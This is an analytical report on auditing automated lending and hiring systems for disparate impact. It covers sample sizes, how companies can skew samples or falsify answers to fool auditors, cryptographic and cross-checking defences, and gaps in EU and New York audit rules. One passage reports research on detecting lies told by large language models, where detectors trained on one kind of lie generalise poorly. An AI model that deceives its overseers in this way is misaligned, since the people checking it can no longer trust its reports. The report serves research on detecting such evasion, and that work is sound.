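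Certification gives the company the benefit of the doubt, whereas a stricter pass mark requires the company to show that it complies. The auditor calculates the lower 95% confidence bound for the ratio and passes the company only if this bound is at least 0.8. The table shows the measured ratio that a company needs to pass if it has two groups of equal size and approves 22.5% of applicants overall. The last column gives the chance that a company with equal approval rates fails.

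| Records | Stricter pass mark | Chance that an equal company fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 80% |
| 2,000 | 0.92 | 31% |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 0.87 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | under 0.1% |

With 700 records, no pass mark would work. Even a measured ratio of 1 has a lower bound of 0.79.

A stricter pass mark also makes tampering harder, because a dishonest auditee has to skew its sample more. Raising the mark from 0.8 to 0.9 increases D and reduces the number of records the best test needs for 95% power.

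| True ratio | Pass mark of 0.8 | Pass mark of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 710 | 450 |
| 0.6 | 1,700 | 860 |
| 0.7 | 7,300 | 2,000 |

The reduction in records is largest for companies just below the original mark, which are the hardest to catch. But the auditor would also fail many honest companies. With 2,000 records and a mark of 0.9, the auditor would fail about one in five companies with equal approval rates and most companies with a true ratio of 0.85, even though they meet the 0.8 standard. The auditor can reduce this harm by letting a company that fails submit more records and be judged against a lower mark. A company confident of its system then has a reason to submit 10,000 records instead of 2,000.

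## Do more records help if the company changes its answers or its model?

A larger sample makes tilting harder only if every record shows the decision the auditee made. In many audits, the auditor has no such records. It collects or invents cases, sends them to the auditee's system as queries and calculates the fairness measure from the answers. The auditee can't tilt the selection, because it doesn't choose the cases, but it can return answers that differ from those its customers get. Extra queries alone do almost nothing to reveal this. The auditor needs to know some of the true answers, keep the auditee from knowing which answers count, or see more of the model than its answers.

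### How many answers the auditee has to falsify

A false answer changes one group's approval rate by 1 divided by the number of queries from that group, so it has the most effect in the smaller group. From this, Godinot and colleagues derive the minimum number of false answers that an auditee needs to pass:

false answers ≥ (true gap − tolerance) × queries from the smaller group

A company needs only a few false answers to bring its measured gap within the tolerance. If an auditor sends 400 queries, 200 from each group, and the true gap exceeds the tolerance by one percentage point, two false answers are enough (0.01 × 200). The lender has a gap of 15 points, so with a tolerance of five points it would need 20 false answers out of 400.

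To catch them, the auditor can include check items, which are queries whose true answers it already knows. It may have learned them by using the system as an ordinary customer, or by paying people to label the cases. One wrong answer to a check item exposes the auditee. The chance of this is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × a ÷ n)^k

where a is the number of false answers, n the number of queries, k the number of check items and q the probability that the auditee fails to recognise a check item. An auditee that recognises one will answer it truthfully. The table uses 400 queries, two equal groups and a q of 0.8.

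| Gap to hide, beyond the tolerance | False answers | Detection with 5 check items | Detection with 50 check items | Check items for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 2% | 18% | 750 |
| 5 points | 10 | 10% | 64% | 150 |
| 10 points | 20 | 18% | 87% | 75 |

An auditor who can obtain a few dozen true answers can catch large deceptions fairly easily, but not small ones. Catching the one-point deception reliably would take more check items than the audit has queries.

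### Why a larger audit is no safer

Detection depends on a ÷ n, the share of answers that are false. Dividing the minimum number of false answers by the number of queries gives

a ÷ n = (true gap − tolerance) × smaller group's share of the queries

The chance of catching false answers does not depend on the size of the audit. With 4,000 queries instead of 400, the auditee needs 20 false answers instead of two to hide the same single point of the gap, but these are still 0.5% of the total, and five check items still have a 2% chance of finding one. The larger audit reduces chance error, but this only makes the auditor's measurement of a false gap more precise. With a tilted sample, by contrast, each additional record adds evidence against the auditee.

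The larger audit has room for more check items, and those do help. If the auditor increases the check items from five to 50 along with the queries, the chance of detection rises from 2% to 18%. But it would rise just as much with 50 check items in the original 400 queries.

Manipulation is also harder to detect when one group is much smaller than the other. If only 40 of the 400 queries come from the smaller group, the lender can hide ten points of the gap with four false answers instead of 20, and the chance of catching it with 50 check items falls from 87% to 33%. An auditor that chooses its own queries can avoid this by sending equal numbers from each group.

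The auditor can also choose check items that the lender would gain from falsifying. Only false approvals in group B and false refusals in group A narrow the lender's gap. Of every 1,000 applicants, 575 have true answers that could be falsified in one of these ways. If the auditor draws all its check items from this group, each has an 8.7% chance of receiving a false answer instead of 5%, and the auditor catches the ten-point deception 97% of the time with 50 check items.

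### Hiding the audit set

An auditee that can see which queries the auditor will use can falsify exactly as many answers as it needs. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that hides this from it:

1. The auditor and the auditee agree on a large candidate set of cases.
2. The auditee labels every case and sends the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from the full table of answers, which commits it to those answers.
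3. The auditor picks its audit set at random from the candidates and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones it took.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and checks the answers to its check items.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method. The auditor encrypts the position of the answer it wants. The auditee combines this request with its whole table and sends back a result that only the auditor can decrypt. Because the calculation involves every entry, the auditee can't tell which one the auditor wanted. With a table of one gibibyte, a retrieval took about 0.12 seconds and used less than a megabyte of traffic. The auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit of the same size, which matters to a company worried about its trade secrets.

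Godinot and colleagues tested the idea on records of credit card customers, the COMPAS data on defendants, and HateDay, a collection of Twitter posts. They trained a model on each dataset, measured the model's gap between groups, and assumed the auditee wanted to hide half of that gap. The candidate set was twice the size of the audit set. The last two columns of the table give the chance of detection with 50 check items.

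| Data and groups compared | True gap | False answers, audit set known | False answers, audit set hidden | Detection, known | Detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 2.8 points | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, education | 4.4 points | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 0.9 points | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit cards, age | 2.7 points | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
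| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 points | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.8 points | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the audit set roughly doubled the chance of detection when that chance was small. On HateDay, where the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases, even 50 check items almost never exposed the auditee.

The number of false answers rose fourfold, but half of that increase merely reflects the larger table that the auditee has to fill in. The chance of detection depends on the share of false answers, which only doubled. The share doubled because the auditee can't see the audit set and has to allow for an unlucky draw. To be reasonably sure of passing, it must bring the gap in the candidate set below the tolerance by a safety margin:

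safety margin = √(2 × ln(4 ÷ δ) ÷ audited cases in the smaller group)

where δ is the chance of failing that the auditee accepts, here 20%. In all seven settings, this margin is larger than the tolerance itself, so the auditee has to remove its whole gap instead of half of it. A candidate set ten times as large would require ten times as many false answers, but their share would stay the same, and so would the chance of detection. A larger audit set would even shrink the safety margin, because the auditee would have less reason to fear an unlucky draw.

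The percentages in the table come from the detection formula, not from simulated attacks, and they probably overstate the chance of detection. The safety margin is based on a cautious inequality, and an auditee willing to rely on the usual normal approximation could use a smaller one. For COMPAS and race, it would then need about 94 false answers instead of 156, and the chance of detection would be about 75%, not much above the 68% for a known audit set.

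The auditee still knows the candidate set and can falsify its answers to all of it. A stronger protocol would have the auditee run its model on encrypted queries it can't read, but this is slow and often requires changes to the model. If the candidate cases don't resemble the auditee's real customers, passing the audit is weak evidence of how the auditee treats those customers.

All these defences depend on the auditor being honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that cryptographic proofs of fairness do too, because they show that a calculation is correct but not that the auditor used the model's real answers in it. The paper studies a company that works through a colluding auditor.

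### Comparing two sources of answers

A more general remedy is to compare what the auditee tells the auditor with what it tells everyone else, which check items do on a small scale. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public interface, which they could detect only because they had access to both.

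*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor with only one source can't detect false answers that meet the fairness threshold, however many queries it sends. The company can reply as a fair model would, and an honest company with such a model would send the same replies.

A second source rarely matches the first perfectly. For example, the auditor may see a user's name but not the recorded gender, and have to guess the gender from the name. Some answers will then disagree even if the auditee is honest. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore count the disagreements and flag the auditee only if there are more than matching errors would produce. On the Adult data, they guessed gender from names with 94.2% accuracy and detected manipulation 70% of the time, using 127 cross-checks out of 750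 queries.

Imperfect matching makes manipulation harder to detect. Suppose 5% of the lender's answers are false. With perfect matching, a single disagreement proves manipulation, and 127 cross-checks would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. With 94.2% accuracy, an honest lender would produce about seven disagreements in 127 cross-checks and the dishonest one about 13. To keep false alarms below 5%, the auditor can flag a lender only if it has 13 or more disagreements, which would catch the dishonest lender just over half the time. With 500 cross-checks, the auditor would catch the dishonest lender about 97% of the time. More data therefore helps here, but only if it comes from the source that the auditee doesn't control.

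The auditor must also measure the matching error independently, using a census or a survey. If the company supplies that figure, it can overstate the error until its false answers look like ordinary mismatches.

### What the auditor knows and the auditee does not

An auditor that can't find out the auditee's true answers can still check the answers it receives if it has a set of cases with known correct outcomes. It can test whether those answers are as accurate as a competent system's. Falsified answers will often be wrong, so too many errors suggest manipulation.

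Public data don't help an auditor detect manipulated answers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, represent the auditor's knowledge as the set of all models it would find plausible. At least one of these models must be fair, since otherwise the auditor could declare the auditee unfair without an audit. An auditee that knows the set can therefore answer as a plausible and fair model would, and pass the checks for both plausibility and fairness. A well-known benchmark dataset gives the auditee this knowledge, so the auditor has to collect its own cases and keep them private.

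Private data help, but often not enough. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits on American employment records and celebrity portraits, and measured how much of the demographic parity gap an auditee could hide before its error rate revealed the manipulation. The auditee could hide 10 to 20 percentage points, which in almost every case was the whole gap. When they increased the number of audited cases from 100 to 5,000, the amount the auditee could hide fell to zero in only one of the four settings, where the model predicted whether the person in a portrait was smiling.

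Smiling is easy to recognise, so competent models all have similar error rates and the auditor can set a strict limit. On harder tasks, competent models' error rates vary more. If a competent system may get anywhere from 10% to 20% of cases wrong, an auditee with a true error rate of 12% can add many false answers without looking suspicious. A larger audit measures the auditee's error rate more precisely but doesn't narrow the range of rates the auditor has to accept.

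The method also depends on the correct outcomes showing a gap between the groups. Without one, the theoretical chance of detection is zero, because making the answers look fair doesn't make them less accurate.

### An exception for random falsification

More queries can reveal the truth if the auditee falsifies its answers erratically. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, study an auditor that submits one person from each group and learns only which of them the system favours. The auditor repeats each comparison with many similar people and accepts the most common answer. This works if each answer is false with a probability below one half, whatever has gone before, and if the system treats similar people alike. The number of repetitions is

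repetitions = 2 ÷ (1 − 2β)² × ln(2N₀ ÷ δ)

where β is the chance that a single repetition gives the wrong answer, N₀ the number of different comparisons and δ the acceptable chance of error. For 100 comparisons and a δ of 5%, the auditor needs 26 repetitions of each if β is 0.1, and 415 if it is 0.4.

In an experiment on COMPAS with a simple linear model, Ajarra and Basu let the auditee falsify answers with a probability of 0.40. The average error in the measured gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The error of a rival method that tries to reconstruct the whole model rose from 0 to 0.074. There were only five runs, but the result agrees with the theory.

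The exception is narrow, because a company that wants to hide a gap has no reason to falsify its answers at random. If it gives the same false answer to all similar cases, the most common answer is also false, and repeating the question only seems to confirm it.

### A model changed after the audit

Even truthful answers describe only the model that produced them. Facebook changed its algorithm without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation. Similarly, an auditor who tests a lender's model in March has no guarantee that the lender is still using it in June.

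Verma and colleagues calculate how far an auditee could go if it kept its decision in every audited case and changed whatever it liked elsewhere. The demographic parity gap can then rise by at least

(N − B) ÷ s_max

B is the number of audited cases, and s_max is the number of people in the larger group. N is the number of people whose decisions the auditee could reverse to widen the gap, namely those refused in the favoured group and those approved in the other. If B exceeds N, the bound is zero.

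Suppose the lender has 5,000 applicants in each group. It refuses 3,500 people in group A and approves 750 in group B, so N is 4,250. After an audit of 400 cases, the gap can rise from 15 points to 92, an increase of (4,250 − 400) ÷ 5,000, or 77 points.

| Cases audited (B) | Largest gap after the audit |
|---|---|
| 400 | 92 points |
| 1,000 | 80 points |
| 2,000 | 60 points |
| 4,250 | 15 points |

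These figures are exact for groups of equal size, and they assume that the auditor picks the cases that restrict the auditee most. If the auditor draws 400 cases at random instead, only about 170 will be among the 4,250 that matter, and the gap can reach 97 points.

When the company changes its answers or its model, the fraction of records inspected matters much more than the number, unlike with tilted samples. If the lender had 100,000 applicants in each group, an audit of 4,250 cases would still allow a gap of 96 points. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to inspect 85,000 cases, far more than any ordinary audit covers.

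The bound describes what the auditee could do in principle. A lender with a gap of 92 points would be approving almost everyone in group A and almost nobody in group B, which would probably ruin it and certainly attract attention. The bound also assumes that the auditee can use any model, including one that has memorised the audited cases. In experiments with ordinary logistic regression and small neural networks, Verma and colleagues found much smaller changes. On COMPAS, with logistic regression, an audit of more than about 50 cases left the auditee very little room for change. Auditing more cases therefore offers some protection if the auditor knows the model is simple, but very little otherwise.

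A second audit is a better remedy than a larger first one. It has to use new cases, because the replacement model gives the same answers as the original on the cases already audited. A few dozen real decisions would be enough to make a drastic change obvious, such as a gap of 92 points.

### More data or deeper access?

An auditor that can't get true answers can ask to see more of how the model produces its answers. Goyal and colleagues tested how much this helps, compared with more data or more computing power. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, each with five inputs, and simulated a developer that reported half of the responses honestly. For the other half, the developer substituted the model's response to a different case, one where the model made the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The auditor trained a neural network to detect the substitutions and tested it on new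 classifiers.

The measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen false response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. The gains are averages over all the amounts of data and computing power tested.

| What the auditor sees | Effect on the AUROC |
|---|---|
| The decision only | about 0.50 |
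| The raw score behind the decision | +0.08 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output | +0.06 |
| The middle hidden layer | almost none |
| The hidden layer nearest the input | +0.05 |

Hidden layers are the intermediate steps of a neural network's calculation. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it keeps details of the case that later layers discard, which makes it easier to tell that the response belongs to somebody else.

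An auditor that saw only decisions did no better than guessing, whether it had one query per classifier or 1,400. When it had access to more of the model than its decisions, more queries helped, up to about 100 per classifier. A larger detector rarely made a difference.

The order was reversed for measuring the fairness gap itself, where more queries helped more than access to the model's internals. In a separate experiment with 1,650 classifiers, raising the number of queries from four to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the auditor's own network was large enough to use them. Access to the internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, because the gap depends only on groups and decisions. An auditor that gives up access in exchange for more data will measure the gap more precisely but will be no better protected against false answers.

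Full access was far from a complete defence in these experiments. The average gains add up to an AUROC of about 0.69, although that average includes auditors with only one query per classifier. The simulated developer also handed over genuine internals from another case, and a developer that invented them might be harder to catch.

A detector may also fail on tricks it was not trained on. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies told by large language models. The AUROC averaged 0.99 for the kind of lie used in training but only 0.67 for other kinds, and extra training data often made detection of those other kinds worse.

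## What do current laws require of audit samples?

The main European and American rules on fairness audits set no minimum number of records. Some use phrases such as "sufficiently representative" or "adequate in size" instead of a number and let the company interpret them. The rules differ more in who may see the full data and in what a company risks by supplying misleading records.

| Rules | Number of records | Representativeness | Access to the full data | Penalty for misleading records |
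|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | Development data must be "sufficiently representative" | Authorities may see development data | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, if given to an authority |
| EU Digital Services Act | None | The auditor's samples must be representative | Auditors may see all relevant data | Up to 1% of turnover, if given to the European Commission |
| US Uniform Guidelines | "Adequate in size" | "Appropriate" to the applicant population | Agencies may inspect the employer's records | None of their own |
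| New York City Local Law 144 | None | None | No right for the auditor | None specific to audit data |

### Representative data in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring and credit. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires the data used to train, validate and test such a system to be "sufficiently representative". The company must assess how much data it needs, and the data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. The article doesn't specify a number of records, a statistical test or an acceptable error rate.

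Article 10 requires development data to be representative of the people the system is intended for, whereas a representativeness test compares an audit sample with the auditee's full data. A lender could develop its system on data that satisfy Article 10 and still give an auditor an unrepresentative sample, because the article doesn't cover samples given to auditors.

Many high-risk systems won't have an outside auditor. For most uses on the Act's main list, including employment and access to essential services, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control". Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 43* states that this procedure does not involve a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to assess products. The company checks its own system, so an audit sample exists only if the company commissions an audit or an authority investigates. Some biometric systems go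 to a notified body, which examines the technical documentation under the European Commission's *Annex VII* and can see the full development datasets if it needs them.

Lafargue and colleagues assume that a supervisory authority can obtain the auditee's full data. Article 74 of the EU AI Act partly supports this, since it gives authorities full access to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require it. For a bank, the authority is normally its financial supervisor. But a lender may have trained its system on old loans and their repayment histories, while the authority needs to know whom the system has approved since. Article 74 also requires this access from providers, the companies that develop systems or have them developed, whereas a bank that bought its system holds the decisions itself. Article 74 doesn't mention records of these decisions, but the authority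 can probably still obtain them, because the Act preserves the general powers in EU product law to demand relevant data.

Article 99 of the Act, reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, allows fines for giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" to authorities or notified bodies in reply to a request. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. A tilted sample could be misleading even if every record in it is genuine. However, a tilted sample given to a private auditor appears to fall outside the clause, unless the company later submits it to an authority that has asked for it.

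The maximum fine for breaching a provider's main duties is higher, at €15 million or 3% of turnover, and this affects how well the smaller fine for deception deters. Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion would always receive the maximum fine, and honest records would certainly reveal its breach. It would pay €30 million if it submitted honest records. If it submitted manipulated ones, it would pay €40 million if the authority detected the deception and nothing otherwise, so deception is cheaper on average unless the chance of detection exceeds 75%. That chance is the power of the test multiplied by the chance that the authority runs one. An authority that tests half of all submissions could never reach 75%, however many records it demanded. Exposure also brings lawsuits and bad publicity, so the chance of detection needed to deter a real company is probably lower.

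Companies don't have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements yet. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Omnibus gives companies more freedom to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Audits by ethnicity or disability need such data, because calculating a ratio between groups requires knowing who belongs to each group.

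### Could technical standards supply a number?

Companies that follow an official "harmonised standard" are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Such a standard could define "sufficiently representative" more precisely. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee on AI, and the convenor of one of its working groups presented the committee's work on Article 10 in Davenport (2025), *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*.

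A standard will add little if it is as vague as the law. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota et al., 2026) examined five laboratories' test reports against an American standard for testing software that analyses DNA from crime scenes. All five could be interpreted as compliant, although each fell short of the standard's aims. Requirements to "address" or "consider" a matter allowed a laboratory to comply with little or no testing. Five reports from another field are limited evidence, but Article 10's requirement for "an assessment of the availability, quantity and suitability" of data could be interpreted just as loosely.

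Jin and colleagues also note that laboratories are supposed to establish the range of DNA samples for which their software has performed acceptably. In two federal cases, the courts excluded the software's results because the samples lay outside the laboratory's range. A court could apply a stated minimum number of records in much the same way.

### Audits of large online platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives auditors more control over the data. The largest platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to all relevant data. The audit covers all of the platform's legal duties, including its duty to assess risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. It need not include a disparate impact ratio.

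Under the European Commission's detailed rules of 2024, the auditor chooses its sample sizes and sampling methods, but the samples must be representative. Where relevant, the auditor must account for changes to the service during the year, personalisation by algorithms, and particular groups such as minors. The rules set no minimum sample size. An auditor that draws its own sample from the full data leaves the platform little chance to bias the sample, although the platform could still falsify the data itself.

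### The four-fifths rule and small numbers

The four-fifths rule belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four American federal agencies adopted in 1978. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", but it may not if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is statistically and practically significant. If an employer hires 6 of 20 men and 3 of 20 women, its ratio is 0.5, but chance could easily produce such a gap. If another hires 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,700 of 10,000 women, its ratio is 0.9, but the gap is nearly five standard deviations from zero, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Whether three percentage points matter in practice is a question of judgement.

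Under the Guidelines, employers should also keep records that show how their selection procedures affect each group. Those with many applicants may keep these records for only a sample, provided it is "appropriate in terms of the applicant population and adequate in size". The employer draws this sample itself, and the Guidelines don't define "adequate". If the employer keeps no other records, the authority has no reference data, so nobody can later test whether the sample was skewed. Agencies may infer adverse impact from missing data when an employer keeps no records at all and has unusually few workers from the group in question.

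In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Guidelines, which would remove the official source of the 0.8 mark but leave the underlying law in place. Workers can still sue for disparate impact, which the Supreme Court accepted as a form of employment discrimination in *Griggs* in 1971 and Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

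Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires companies to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them, but the Act sets no threshold like the 0.8 mark for how large a difference is too large. A European authority would have to choose a threshold before it could calculate a sample size.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the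 two, then divides it by the rate of the most selected group. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the result. Employers therefore have less reason to manipulate a sample, although a low published ratio may still lead to lawsuits and bad publicity.

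The rule is much stricter about the auditor than about the data. The auditor may not have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. But the employer or vendor supplies the records, and the rule doesn't require the auditor to receive all of them, draw the sample or compare it with the full data. The published summary must explain where the data came from and give the number of applicants in each group, so outsiders can at least estimate the chance error.

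#### An undefined standard

An audit must normally use "historical data", meaning records from the tool's actual use. An employer may use test data instead if it has too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit. The rule doesn't define this phrase, which statisticians apply to a result, such as a difference between groups too large to attribute to chance. An audit of a tool that treats everyone equally should usually find no significant difference, however many records the auditor uses. The department presumably meant enough records for a reliable result, but the number needed can vary tenfold or more with the size of the bias the auditor wants to detect.

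In one of the rule's examples, six months of records is too little data, and in another, three years is enough, but neither example gives a number of applicants.

#### Groups below 2%

The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio.

A group's percentage of the sample is a poor guide to whether the group is large enough to judge. Under the 2% threshold, an auditor has to report a ratio for a group of four in an audit of 168 people, but may leave out a group of 1,900 in an audit of 100,000, even though the auditor could measure that group's selection rate fairly well.

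Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, call the 2% exclusion consistent with the federal Guidelines. However, the Guidelines measure the 2% against the local labour force or the employer's workforce, whereas New York measures it against the data used in the audit. In New York, the selection of records can therefore determine whether a group may be excluded.

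#### What 168 people can show

The department illustrates its rule with an audit of 168 applicants, divided into 14 groups by sex and ethnicity. Ten of the 14 groups have a ratio below 0.8, but a chi-square test gives a statistic of about 12, far below the 22.4 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the tool treated all 14 groups equally, the statistic would average 13. The test is only approximate with such small groups, but the differences between them look much like chance.

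One of the groups consists of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. Their ratio is 1, but it would have been 0.67 if one of the three had scored below the median. Even the comparison between 92 men and 76 women is imprecise, with a ratio of 0.82 and a 95% interval from about 0.60 to 1.13.

A larger example in the same rule contains an arithmetic error. The table by ethnicity lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom 204 were selected, but the table by sex and ethnicity lists only 395, of whom 172 were selected. The smaller figures agree with the totals for men and women, and using them lowers the group's ratio from 0.97 to 0.84. Simple checks like this don't need the full data, but the rule doesn't require anyone to do them.

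#### Pooled records

Several employers that use the same tool may share one audit. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own historical data, but the rule sets no minimum contribution. Suppose an employer contributes 1,000 records, half from each of two groups, and selects 30% of one group and 15% of the other. The ratio of its selection rates is 0.5. If the other employers contribute 19,000 records, also split evenly, and select 22.5% of both groups, the pooled ratio is 0.97.

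Pooling records from several employers conceals an individual employer's result, even if every record is genuine and the pool correctly describes the average use of the tool. Collecting more records from the other employers conceals it further. A representativeness test could reveal the difference if the authority compared the pool with the employer's own data, but the employer would have broken no rule.

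### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every New York audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. About three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not identify the kind of data in the remaining 9%.

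Some of the test data had no clear connection with the tool. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Another audit used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group. With random scores, a larger sample would only bring the ratios closer to 1, however the tool scored real applicants.

About 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. An earlier study of 13 reports, which Gerchick and colleagues summarise, found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. Both results can be true because each audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios are below 0.8 and an audit makes 20 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is 56%. An authority that treated any such ratio as a warning would flag about half of all audits, some of them only because of chance errors in small groups.

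#### Missing groups

In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. The auditor has to leave these people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change each result:

selected ÷ (applied + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applied + missing)

In the city's larger example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, which is 0.84 times the highest group's selection rate. Another 250 applicants had an unknown sex or ethnicity. If all 250 were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27%, if the tool rejected all 250, to 66%, if it selected them all. Their ratio could then be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, assuming the highest group's rate stayed the same.

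By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The method assumes that the missing people all belong to a single group, which is unlikely. When Gerchick and colleagues instead spread them across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Even with ten times as many applicants, the limits would be just as far apart if the same share were missing.

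#### Employers that publish nothing

*Null Compliance* reports that the audits are hard to find. Students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the study, counts 14 audit reports among 267 employers with open jobs in the city. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or carries more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test.

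Employers that published an audit didn't always repeat it. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the original, so they gave little or no information about how the tool had performed since.

None of these studies can show how often employers skew their samples, because the published summaries contain only totals and outsiders have no full data to compare them with. Gerchick and colleagues do cite research in which auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law left room for cherry-picking.

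### Who checks the audits?

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of its work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department had not followed its own procedure for reviewing audits or consulted the city's technology office. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

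*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how employers published the results. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI Consulting, which conducts many of these audits and so has an interest in how the city enforces the law. A skewed sample would be much harder to find than these problems, because a summary based on one can be complete, consistent and correctly published.

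The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, to consult technical experts, and to use interviews, demonstrations of tools and reviews of system documentation. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Job applicants are poorly placed to complain about a skewed sample, since they see neither the sample nor the full data.

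Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day for using a tool without a valid audit or failing to publish the results. The city's rule has no separate penalty for giving an auditor misleading records. An authority might argue that an audit based on a skewed sample is invalid, but it would first have to prove that the sample was skewed.

The department has since become better equipped to do so. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, reports that the department has a larger budget, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. The note is mainly about consumer protection, but it advises companies to list their automated hiring tools and prepare for an investigation. It also says the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If that power extends to hiring data, the department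 could demand an employer's full records and compare them with the audit sample.

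## What minimum could regulators set, and who should draw the sample?

Lafargue and colleagues advise authorities to require large samples, combine several tests and avoid letting the auditee choose which records are audited. They don't specify how large the samples should be, and current laws don't set a size either. A regulator could define the minimum as a fixed number of records, a share of the dataset, a number for each group, or a required statistical power to detect a stated amount of hidden bias. A rule that suits one company can be useless for another, so it helps to try each rule on two lenders, one with 2,000 records and one with 2 million.

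### Four ways to write the rule

Both lenders have two groups of equal size. They approve 30% of one group and 15% of the other, except in the "rare" columns, where the rates are 3% and 1.5%. The table gives the chance that the best test of group and decision detects a tilt from 0.5 to 0.8, with a 5% false alarm rate. The "rare" figures are rough for the smallest samples, which would contain only a handful of approvals.

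| Minimum | Sample from 2,000 | Power | Power, rare | Sample from 2 million | Power | Power, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 records | 1,000 | over 99% | 46% | 1,000 | 99% | 29% |
| 10% of the data | 200 | 58% | 13% | 200,000 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% of the data | 400 | 87% | 19% | 400,000 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 350 per group | 700 | 99% | 31% | 700 | 95% | 23% |

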